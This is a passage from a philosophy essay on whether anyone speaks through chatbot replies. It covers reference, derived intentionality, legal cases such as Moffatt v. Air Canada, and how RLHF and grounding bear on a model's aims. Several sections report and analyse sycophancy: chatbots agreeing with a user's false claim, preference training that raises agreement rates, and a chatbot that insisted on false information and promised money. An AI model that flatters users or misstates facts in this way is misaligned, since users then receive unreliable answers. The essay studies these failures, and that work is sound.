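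In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that Mandelkern and Linzen have left out the intention to preserve a word's reference as it passes from one speaker to the next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that picking up a word from a community is not enough to inherit its reference. The intention required can be very slight. Someone who learns "Peano" from a web page has this intention if she acquired a concept of Peano from the page and that concept now explains her use of the name. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think language models have concepts of this kind.

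Ostertag also argues that a word's causal history can't fix its reference by itself. Whenever people have used the word "water" in the presence of H2O, they have also used it in the presence of oxygen, because H2O contains oxygen. The word's history therefore leads back to both, and doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Saying that we defer to chemists doesn't help much, because what chemists mean by "water" varies with the work they are doing.

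This is a real difficulty for the claim that history alone makes a word refer, but it bears less directly on language models. A child who learns "water" from her parents doesn't have to work out why it refers to H2O. Her intention to use the word as they do wouldn't explain why either, because that intention only passes on whatever reference the word already has. If other people's practices and dispositions settled what the word refers to, a newcomer could take over that reference. It is still disputed whether the newcomer would need the intention Kripke describes to do so.

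Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker might need some intention for her words to have meaning, but it would have to be one that a small child can have without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a language model could have it. Grindrod mentions another response, from the philosopher Emma Borg, that even if people needed intentions to set up a linguistic convention, it doesn't follow that everyone who later uses it needs them.

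Stone and Stojnić explain Kripke's aardvark differently. They say that the owner has coined a new word that happens to be spelled like the emperor's name. As we would expect if these are two words, "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. The aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor because it has its own history, which began when the owner named the animal. Kripke introduced his condition to deal with such cases. If we can deal with them in another way, we have less reason to accept the condition, though it might still be correct.

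Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also do without the intention. They propose that a system can denote the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model has learned under that name, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that assigns one source to each spelling, but less serious for Stone and Stojnić, who count names with different histories as different words and rely on the network's ability to distinguish them by context.

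Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can intend to use a word as others do, or if borrowing a word doesn't require that intention. He doubts both. Ordinary examples won't easily settle whether the intention is required, because people who pick up a word nearly always have it. The case for dropping the requirement is that slips of the tongue and the aardvark make sense without it, and I think that makes the reply more plausible than its rivals, at least for sentences as simple as the one about Madrid.

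### True, and said by no one

If the reply succeeds, it refutes the claim that chatbot output is meaningless. It doesn't refute the no-speaker view, because the first four premises of the argument for that view aren't about what words mean. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could be a true sentence on a user's screen even though no one has told her anything.

Stone and Stojnić accept this separation. They argue that we can explain why ChatGPT's sentences are meaningful without crediting it with a mind or intentions, and they warn against confusing what a sentence means with what the system has asserted. They imagine different systems that could have produced Guinzburg's dialogue. In one, hidden human workers write all the replies at great speed. In another, a mindless program retrieves passages from a collection of texts and stitches them together. The words would mean the same whether they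 came from the workers, the program or a neural network. But the workers would be speaking to Guinzburg and the program would not, so she can't tell from the meaning of the words whether anyone is speaking to her.

Sentences with "I" are more awkward for someone who accepts both the reply and the no-speaker view. "I" ordinarily refers to the person speaking. If no one is speaking, it isn't obvious whom ChatGPT's claim to be reading every word was about, or why it was false. One solution is that "I" refers to the system that produced the words. A label on a vending machine that reads "I'm out of order" is about the machine, although the machine isn't telling anyone anything. On this reading, ChatGPT's claim was false because the system had not retrieved the essays. In "I'm sorry, I was wrong," the second part may well be true, because the system's earlier answer may have been wrong, but "I'm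 sorry" is true only if the system can be sorry.

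## Do makers, deployers or users supply the missing intention?

The label on a vending machine is about the machine because a person wrote it and stuck it there. Chatbot replies may depend on people in a similar way. Many people wrote the training text, engineers built the system, a company put it on a website and a user typed the question, all with intentions of their own. The reply from derived intentionality uses these intentions to challenge premise 4, that no human being had a communicative intention for this particular reply. This challenge is compatible with the chatbot itself intending nothing.

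### Maps, shopping lists and a drinks machine

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which is broader than intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything.

The philosopher John Searle thought that only mental states have intrinsic intentionality. A street map of Madrid is about Madrid because someone drew it to show the streets and others use it to find their way. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs because the shopper wrote it to remind herself to buy some. Both have derived intentionality. Klawitter explains in *Intentionality of perception* that Searle took the same view of speech acts, which can represent things only because mental states already do. Searle also recognised "as-if" intentionality, which Jafarov (2019) covers in a dissertation on his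 work. If we say that a dry lawn is thirsty, we are speaking figuratively, and nothing in the lawn is about water.

On Searle's view, the Madrid reply can be about Madrid in the way a map can, if people have given it that meaning. But saying that the chatbot itself wants to inform us would be like saying that a lawn is thirsty, so if anyone is speaking, it must be one of the people involved.

Daniel Dennett denied that human minds are special in this respect. Suppose the shopper leaves her list at home and remembers the items. Something in her brain now does what the ink did, and Dennett says it is about eggs in the same derived way. His book *The Intentional Stance* traces human intentionality to natural selection. On his account, our brain states are about food or predators because states that tracked such things helped our ancestors survive, much as a machine's states are about whatever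 its designers built it to track.

One of Dennett's examples is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Panama used to have coins made from the same blanks, and these machines can't tell them from quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama, Dennett thinks that whether it makes a mistake when it accepts a local coin depends on why it is there. If the local Pepsi franchise picked it because it could detect Panamanian coins, then accepting one is correct and accepting a quarter is an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle could agree about the machine, but he thought there was always a further fact about what a person's thoughts mean, which Dennett denied.

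If Dennett is right, we can't dismiss a chatbot's intentions just because they came from its designers and training. Our own intentions would be derived too, and we still tell each other things. But this doesn't show that a chatbot tells us anything, since the drinks machine also has derived intentionality and doesn't tell anybody anything. Both philosophers accept that people can give meaning to marks and machines, so we can ask what makers, deployers and users each contribute to a chatbot's reply without deciding which philosopher is right.

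### The authors of the training text

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine how much the meaning of a model's output could depend on the people whose writing it learned from. They develop a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Any meaning in its output would then have to derive from the original human text. For example, when a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and it still does on a photocopy of the page, even if the copy was made by accident.

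Unlike a photocopier, however, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer this objection by imagining a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false but meaningful, even though perhaps nobody has written it before. The name gets its meaning from earlier uses of "Plato", and the sentence gets its structure from the one about Shakespeare. A program that draws every word at random preserves no such structure. If it happened to print the sentence about Shakespeare, Lederman and Mahowald would call that a fluke and say the string as a whole meant nothing.

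A large language model therefore needs something besides grammar to bind its words together, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They conclude that a model passes on the intelligibility of its training text, so even its new sentences can inherit their meaning from human ones.

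This explains how the authors could give the Madrid reply its content, but it doesn't make any of them its speaker. A biographer speaks to someone who reads a photocopy of her book, since she wrote it for whoever might read it. If a chatbot reproduces a whole poem, the poet may be speaking to the user in the same way. But the Madrid reply answers a question that no author of the training text had seen. Many of them wrote that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but none was telling this user so, and the network didn't copy its sentence from any one of them.

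### A name that no author used

Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if no author had ever called him that, it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. They also describe a harder case, in which a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they didn't exist.

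Lederman and Mahowald consider whether other people's intentions could fill the gap. The people who rate replies during post-training might supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task well enough. Readers might fill the gap instead. In a simple version of this idea, a word means whatever a reader would take it to mean, but then letters that the wind had blown into the sand would also mean something. In Cappelen and Dever's more careful version, meaning depends on what an interpreter could come to know. Lederman and Mahowald object with the example of a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before rain. We could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't be speaking English.

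Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. A good explanation of this kind has to be accurate, apply in many circumstances and make predictions that are easy to work out. ELIZA fails this test because its rules predict its mistakes better than supposed beliefs and intentions do. Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could reasonably decide that large language models pass. They claim only that new names provide some evidence of intentions in the interpretationist sense, and they have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anyone.

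The user's intentions may explain more than Lederman and Mahowald allow. She asked for a made-up name that would stand for a real person, and the reply gives facts about that person in ordinary words. A reader can work out from those facts who Marion Starlight is, much as a reader of a detective story can work out who "the murderer" is. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random word generator had produced the prompt and no user had intended anything. But on their own account, a sentence from such a generator is meaningless, so it is hard to be confident that a name introduced in response to it would refer to Robespierre.

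If the model does have the intention they describe, that intention would be its own rather than borrowed from people. It would also be an intention about what a name stands for, which falls short of an intention to get a user to believe something.

### What the makers intended

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot's words get their reference from the purpose for which people designed it. It starts with a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and use the same bank. Each gets automatic messages that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, yet each message is for only one of them. The paper attributes this to a standing intention that the bank and its customers share. Similarly, a thermostat's display of "70.3 F" can be true because its designers meant the display to give the temperature.

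The article applies this to ChatGPT, whose designers wanted it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. When it works as they intended, its sentences are true and refer to the right people and places. An exact duplicate that arose by accident would not produce truths, because nobody designed or trained it. The article prefers this explanation to one based on the history of words in the training text. In its view, training uses that text only as data about word sequences, as someone might count the uses of "and" in philosophy books without caring about their content. But it also accepts that training gives a model an implicit grasp of meanings, which is much more than a count of "and" could provide.

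Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model for different reasons, one to measure how probable various sentences are and the other to make a chatbot. They think it would be odd if the same sentence had a meaning when it came from the chatbot but not when it came from the measuring tool. Someone who accepts Dennett's story about the drinks machine might answer that purposes often make this kind of difference.

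Purposes matter more for some outputs than others. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank whose AI system gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie the number 550, and she wonders what makes it an assessment of her creditworthiness. The programmers had trained the network on millions of old cases until its numbers came close to the scores that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program might have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation. On its own, the number 550 could mean almost anything, so its meaning depends on a purpose or a history of this kind. The Madrid reply depends on these less because it is already an English sentence.

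Even if the makers' purpose helps to give a reply its content, intending to build a useful assistant is different from intending to say a particular thing. A museum director who hires a guide wants visitors to learn about the paintings. If the guide tells a visitor that one painting dates from 1650, the director hasn't told the visitor that, even though she hoped the guide would share such facts.

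False replies make the difference clearer. Suppose a chatbot writes that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Its makers wanted users to get the right answer, so they certainly didn't intend this user to believe that. If the reply meant what its makers generally intended, it would have to mean that Madrid is the capital. The apology is even harder to attribute to the makers. When "I'm sorry, I was wrong" appears on a screen, the engineers don't know that there has been a mistake and aren't sorry about it.

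Makers sometimes write a message themselves, such as a fixed warning that appears whenever a user mentions a certain drug. They are then speaking to the user as directly as a railway company does through its recorded announcements. But they supply at most some of the content of the replies that the network generates.

### Users and make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the user imagines the missing speaker. Mallory accepts the usual arguments that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but denies that people who treat it as meaningful must be deluded. In Mallory's view, they are playing what the philosopher Kendall Walton calls a game of make-believe, in which objects called props determine what the players should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended.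 A chatbot's text is a prop in the same way. When "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears, the user imagines a character telling her so.

Mallory uses this to reinterpret the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. If she had believed the program was a person, she would also have believed she was among the first to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about anyone switching it off at night. Mallory finds it more likely that she was like someone who cries at a play and would rather not have a colleague watching, though her request fits either reading.

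People can also learn facts from make-believe. We can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, without anyone having to believe that Italy is a boot. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false because Siri doesn't say anything, but a listener can still learn from it when the film is on.

But the pretence doesn't explain why the time is right. Friends who play with a Ouija board can imagine that a spirit is answering their questions, but they won't learn film times that way. Mallory agrees that what we can learn from a chatbot depends on how the system works and what its developers trained it on. Some users also aren't pretending. Mallory accepts that a person who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is human, is simply mistaken.

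For people who do pretend, fictionalism offers a gentler version of the projection objection. The reader still supplies the impression of a speaker, but she knows she is doing so. Her pretense doesn't create an actual speaker, just as enjoying the Sherlock Holmes stories doesn't create an actual detective. If "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a promise only within the pretense, the user has no actual promise to rely on. In Mallory's version, the reply has no literal content either. But someone who thinks public language already gives the words their meaning can treat only the speaker as make-believe.

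A user can become the speaker by adopting the words. Mallory mentions an example from Cappelen, in which someone finds a piece of paper with writing on it and uses it to ask for a quarter. He has still asked for the quarter even if the writing turns out to be an accidental ink spill. Similarly, if a woman has a chatbot draft an apology to her sister, then reads it, agrees with it and sends it, she is apologising. She supplies the intention and has to answer for the words. But this doesn't help with replies meant for her. When she asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, she is the audience for the answer, so she can hardly also be the speaker who informs her.

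### Can a company be the speaker?

Many chatbots appear on the website of a business that didn't build the model but wants it to answer customers. Such a business affects what the replies are about. If two shops use the same model, it may write "We accept returns within 30 days" on both sites. "We" refers to a different shop on each site, so the sentence could be true on one and false on the other. The network doesn't have to differ between the two sites, just as the drinks machine didn't have to change when it was moved to Panama.

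It is harder to say whether the shop is telling the customer anything when its chatbot replies. Railway staff chose the words of the announcement "Please mind the gap". A press officer chooses her own words when she answers questions, but she knows the company's position and has the authority to speak for it. No employee chooses the words of a chatbot's reply, and often none foresaw anything like it.

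Automatic announcements are an intermediate case. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari replies that someone who makes an assertion must be able to show the listener a kind of respect, by taking her aims properly into account and acting accordingly, and that present language models can't do this.

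We could accept this about the computer and still think the airport has made an announcement. Suppose its staff have set up the system to announce every gate change. The announcement "Flight 212 now leaves from gate 9" then carries out their decision, even if nobody at the airport is thinking about flight 212. They knew what kinds of message the system would produce and chose which facts should trigger each one. The messages to the two Samuels work in much the same way.

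If companies have intentions at all, they presumably have them through decisions, such as decisions about what to tell customers. A chatbot that looks up a price and inserts it into a fixed sentence carries out such a decision, so the company can be the speaker. The company can also be the speaker if an employee reads and approves each reply. But when the network composes an answer about refunds that nobody has planned or checked, the company has decided only that customers should get answers, not what this answer should say.

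A company could also announce that it will honour whatever its chatbot outputs. It would then have to answer for the words without having meant them, just as someone who signs a blank cheque can commit herself to a sum she never had in mind.

### What the courts have decided

Courts have mostly had to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's words. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt booked the flights and applied within days, and the airline refused to pay.

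Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

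Rivers based this on negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate and hadn't done so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information. Negligent misrepresentation doesn't require anyone to have meant what the chatbot wrote. The best evidence of what Air Canada meant is the linked page, which contradicts the chatbot. So the airline was accountable for a refund rule it had never intended to announce. This is a problem for Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who treated accountability for the truth of an output as a sign of communicative intention.

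Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court ruled a chatbot's replies were the conduct of the company that used it, Aesthetify, which sells beauty treatments. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had called the company's two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records that they have no such specialist qualification. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the decision was not yet final in June because the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper also describes a 2025 California law that stops defendants from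 arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously.

Treating the replies as the company's conduct makes the company responsible for preventing them, but it doesn't show that the company meant them. A haulage firm is likewise responsible for gravel that falls off a badly loaded lorry, even if it didn't intend the gravel to fall.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, alleging that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covered the chatbot's output. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in a video game. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss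 the case on First Amendment grounds, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

Conway's ruling left open whether anyone was speaking, and the parties later settled. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her for not treating the output as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as a report hosted by the Free Speech Center explains. That right protects listeners, so a court could uphold it without identifying a speaker. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the company wasn't the listener, and questions what role it had if it didn't claim to be the publisher either.

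A Chinese case came closer to the question of whether anyone had meant the words. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that a man called Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right. It also wrote that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the company had to keep the chatbot's promise.

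In December 2025 the court dismissed his claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and so can't make a binding declaration of intent. It also held that the promise wasn't the company's declaration, because the chatbot wasn't the company's agent or messenger and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey an intention to pay. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that Liang hadn't shown actual harm, since the false information didn't affect what he went on to do.

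This is consistent with the Canadian decision. Moffatt had lost money by relying on fare information on an airline's own website, and claimed that the airline had been careless. Liang wanted to enforce a promise from a general-purpose chatbot that carried prominent warnings about its accuracy, and the court thought it unreasonable to rely on that promise.

The Hangzhou court's reasoning is close to the no-speaker view, because it found that nobody had made the promise of money in the chatbot's reply. But the court was applying a legal test, and legal tests for a promise don't always require an actual intention. In many legal systems, courts consider how a reasonable person would have understood the words, so a court could find a binding promise that nobody had meant to make.

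## Does post-training tie the words to the world or give them an aim?

If no person meant a particular reply, the speaker could still be the network or the character it writes as. The no-speaker view rejects both, partly because the network learned only to predict text. That is true of a base model, but an assistant is trained further on replies that the network itself wrote. People may have chosen between these replies, or a program may have checked whether they were right. A critic can therefore object that the argument from missing intentions describes base models, which few people talk to.

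Bender acknowledged this training in the 2024 lecture, where she described chatbots as designed to output plausible continuations that are also likely to get high scores from human raters. She still said that when the output is correct, "this is just by chance". If the training favours answers because they are correct, she is wrong. Whether the training also gives the system an aim, such as getting the user to know something, is a separate question.

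### What the training signal depends on

Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it processes text, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the next token in the training text, and P is the probability the network gave it after seeing the earlier tokens. If the text continues with "Madrid", a network that gave "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The training signal depends only on what somebody wrote, so training on a web page that calls Barcelona the capital of Spain makes "Barcelona" more likely, just as training on an atlas makes "Madrid" more likely.

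The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the network to imitate example dialogues. It uses the same loss but usually counts only the assistant's words. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on training a research agent, multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and by 0 if it belongs to the instructions or a tool's output. The training signal now depends on whoever wrote the examples. If they checked their facts, the network will tend to imitate accurate answers, but the loss doesn't distinguish true examples from false ones.

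In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the network writes the replies itself. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the same steps as standard. The network writes several replies to a prompt, people rank them, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. In the usual set-up, if it scores one reply a point higher than another, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater would prefer the first. Developers then adjust the network to maximise:

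E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt, y is the network's reply, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply.
- π is the network in training, considered as a set of probabilities for possible replies. π₀ is the network as it was after the imitation stage.
- E[…] is the average over many prompts and many replies drawn from π.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is zero if they haven't moved.
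- β is a number that sets how heavily this movement counts against the reward.

The penalty is needed because the reward model predicts ratings imperfectly. Without the penalty, the network could learn to write strange text that gets a high score but that no rater would like.

Suppose a user writes, "The capital of Spain is Barcelona, isn't it?" Before this stage, the network corrects her with probability 0.8 and agrees with probability 0.2. The best possible π multiplies each probability by e^(r/β), then rescales them to add up to 1. Let β be 0.5. If the correction scores 1 and the agreement scores 0, the probability of a correction rises to about 0.97. If raters prefer agreeable replies and the scores are reversed, the probability of agreement rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. The formula is the same in both cases, so the raters determine whether the signal depends on facts about Spain.

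Raters can also check some replies better than others. When they read "I'm sorry, I was wrong", they can check whether the earlier answer was wrong, but not whether anything is sorry. They score "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they read it, so the score can't depend on whether a reminder comes. The rater is now often another language model, which is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may pass on its own biases.

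The last kind of training replaces the raters with an automatic check. A program runs the network's code against unit tests, for example, or compares its final answer with an answer key. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers who train models for checkable reasoning and agent work often skip training on preferences entirely. Running code directly tests what the words do, but checking the answer to a geography question is a less direct test, because somebody had to write the answer key.

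A common post-training method samples a group of replies to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply is right, none scores above the average, so the network learns nothing from that question.

### How an internal state could be about Spain

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that post-training can connect a network's internal states to the world. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised about older AI systems. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find only more Chinese characters in each definition, and would never get from the characters to the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors instead of characters.

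Linking the vectors to images wouldn't be enough, because we would then have to ask what makes the images about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem concerns referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
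2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Smoke meets the first condition but not the second. It carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so, and smoke without a fire is not a mistake. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they do. If one of them fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error. A state can represent something only if it can be false, and the second condition explains how it can be.

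Language models can meet the first condition because the people who wrote the training text live in the world and mostly write about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which researchers used the internal states of several models to estimate the coordinates of cities and tell whether two countries share a border, in both cases better than chance. The models' connection to the cities is indirect, but the connection that let Luke's text message be about Peano was indirect too.

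The second condition is harder to meet. The only standard of success in next-token prediction is whether the token matches the text. Post-training can add another. If developers tell raters to reward truthful replies, success depends partly on how things are outside the text. The network then acquires the function of producing true statements, and a state that leads to a false one has misrepresented something. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains why this might be needed, since a causal link to human language may not be enough for reference without a norm for when a representation is correct. Williams and Bayne report a similar view from Butlin and Viebahn, who think a base model's sentences may function only to be probable, while suitable fine-tuning can give sentences the function of being true or informative.

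### The Madrid reply with two groups of raters

Suppose a network has an internal state, M, that becomes active when someone asks about Spain's capital and makes "Madrid" a more likely answer. M carries information about Spain because the people who wrote the training text mostly knew its capital.

One group of raters looks up every answer. They give "Madrid" a high score because Madrid is Spain's capital. M survives post-training because it leads to answers that match the facts, and on the selection theory, this makes M about Spain's capital. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, M would misrepresent it, and these raters would soon start giving "Madrid" low scores.

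Another group of raters looks nothing up and rewards whatever sounds right. "Madrid" sounds right, so it gets the same score and M survives as before, but now because it leads to answers that these raters find plausible. The two kinds of training produce different results for a question that people often get wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, a network trained by the first group should say "Canberra". The second group may have rewarded "Sydney", and if their network's function is to say what sounds right, it is working properly when it gives that answer.

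The second group find "Madrid" plausible because they learned it at school or from a map, so their approval also depends on Spain, though less directly. M is therefore not necessarily a state about raters' opinions, and the theory has to specify whether it is about Spain, what people believe, or what gets a high score. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are nearly always flies, and the state that triggers this could be about flies, food or small dark things.

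In a blog post that followed the final version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a network's states may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because they track features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as we do. M might be about something like the answer that a quiz-setter would accept.

The Madrid reply also raises a question about timing, because a base model will usually answer "Madrid" before post-training begins. If all the network's replies during post-training say "Madrid", the raters have no wrong answer to mark down, so they can hardly have selected M over a rival. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that M persisted because it kept producing true answers. This is plausible if a state can have a function because training would have removed it had it failed, even though it never failed. Biologists make similar claims when they say that selection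 maintains a trait.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces and affect which moves the networks predict. Training selects for these states because tracking the board helps to predict the next move. A prompt might also set a temporary standard, for example by giving the correct colour codes for "red" and "cyan" and asking for the code for "forest green". If something like this holds for geography, M was about Spain before any rater saw a reply, and the octopus story is misleading even about base models.

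The argument remains controversial. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we would gain from grounding if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they don't address whether models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

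Grounding would still bear on who is speaking. If a network's states can be about coconuts, the octopus story is no longer a reason to deny that the network could intend to say something about them.

### When training favours agreement

The Barcelona example is plausible, since chatbots are known to be sycophantic. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that many chatbots gave more positive feedback on things the user had a stake in and often repeated the user's mistakes. The crowd workers whose ratings shaped such systems often preferred a reply that convincingly supported a mistaken user to one that would disappoint her, and the reward models trained on those ratings often scored the supportive reply higher too.

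*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures sycophantic agreement after each stage of training. In the model OLMo-3-7B, the rate more than doubled after training on preferences. It stayed high through later training on checkable answers, perhaps because flattery doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

Human raters who reward flattery can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy in this case. In the preference stage, a fixed rule picked the better reply in 125,000 pairs, and the language model GPT-4.1 picked it in another 125,000. Training on the model-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the rule-based pairs alone. The paper concludes that even neutral preference data can pass on sycophancy, so developers can't be sure of avoiding it just by telling raters not to reward flattery.

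Sycophancy doesn't refute the claim that a network's states are about the world. A network could have M active, and so represent Madrid as the capital, while another state that tracks the user's opinion leads it to write "Yes, Barcelona". Regular errors are also compatible with the selection theory. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is less harmful to them than missing a real predator, and Coelho Mollo and Millière still count the state that causes the reaction as representing a predator.

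The tendency is a bigger problem for the claim that replies have the function of being true. If training rewards both accuracy and agreement, replies may have both functions, and a false reply that agrees with the user may still serve one of them. Any aim behind such a reply could be merely to please, which would fit Bender's suggestion that a chatbot's aims may have little to do with what its sentences mean.

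### From reference to intention

A device can have states about the world without telling anyone anything. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its readings carry information about the temperature, and feedback about their accuracy keeps them doing so, but it seems implausible that the thermometer is making assertions.

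*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* makes a related point about ambiguity. A model might write of a retiring chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position". Even if "the company" refers to a particular firm, there may be no answer to whether the model meant that the firm or the woman was in a strong position.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that maximising reward amounts to a communicative intention, and they don't think newer systems change this. Such systems may add a system prompt, retrieved documents or step-by-step reasoning, but Stone and Stojnić say that these only constrain the output and that the same reward model still guides the choice of reply.

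This description doesn't fit training on checkable answers, where a test can replace the reward model. It is also misleading about a chatbot in use, whose parameters are normally fixed. The reward explains how the network came to be as it is, much as natural selection explains how we did. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants and never rewarded communicative intentions as such, but we have them. So even if the reward doesn't depend on what a particular user believes, training may have produced states directed at her beliefs.

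*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes communicative intentions as fairly definite, lasting for some time and fitting with a person's other intentions and beliefs. They are also often nested, as when a lecturer explains an objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching a course. The paper questions whether language models have anything so stable, since the same model would give correct facts about birds when prompted to be a scientist and claim that birds are robots when prompted to be a conspiracy theorist. It also says that they can't plan over long periods. Both points concerned models of GPT-4's generation, and the one about planning is less convincing for agents that now carry out long tasks using tools and stored notes.

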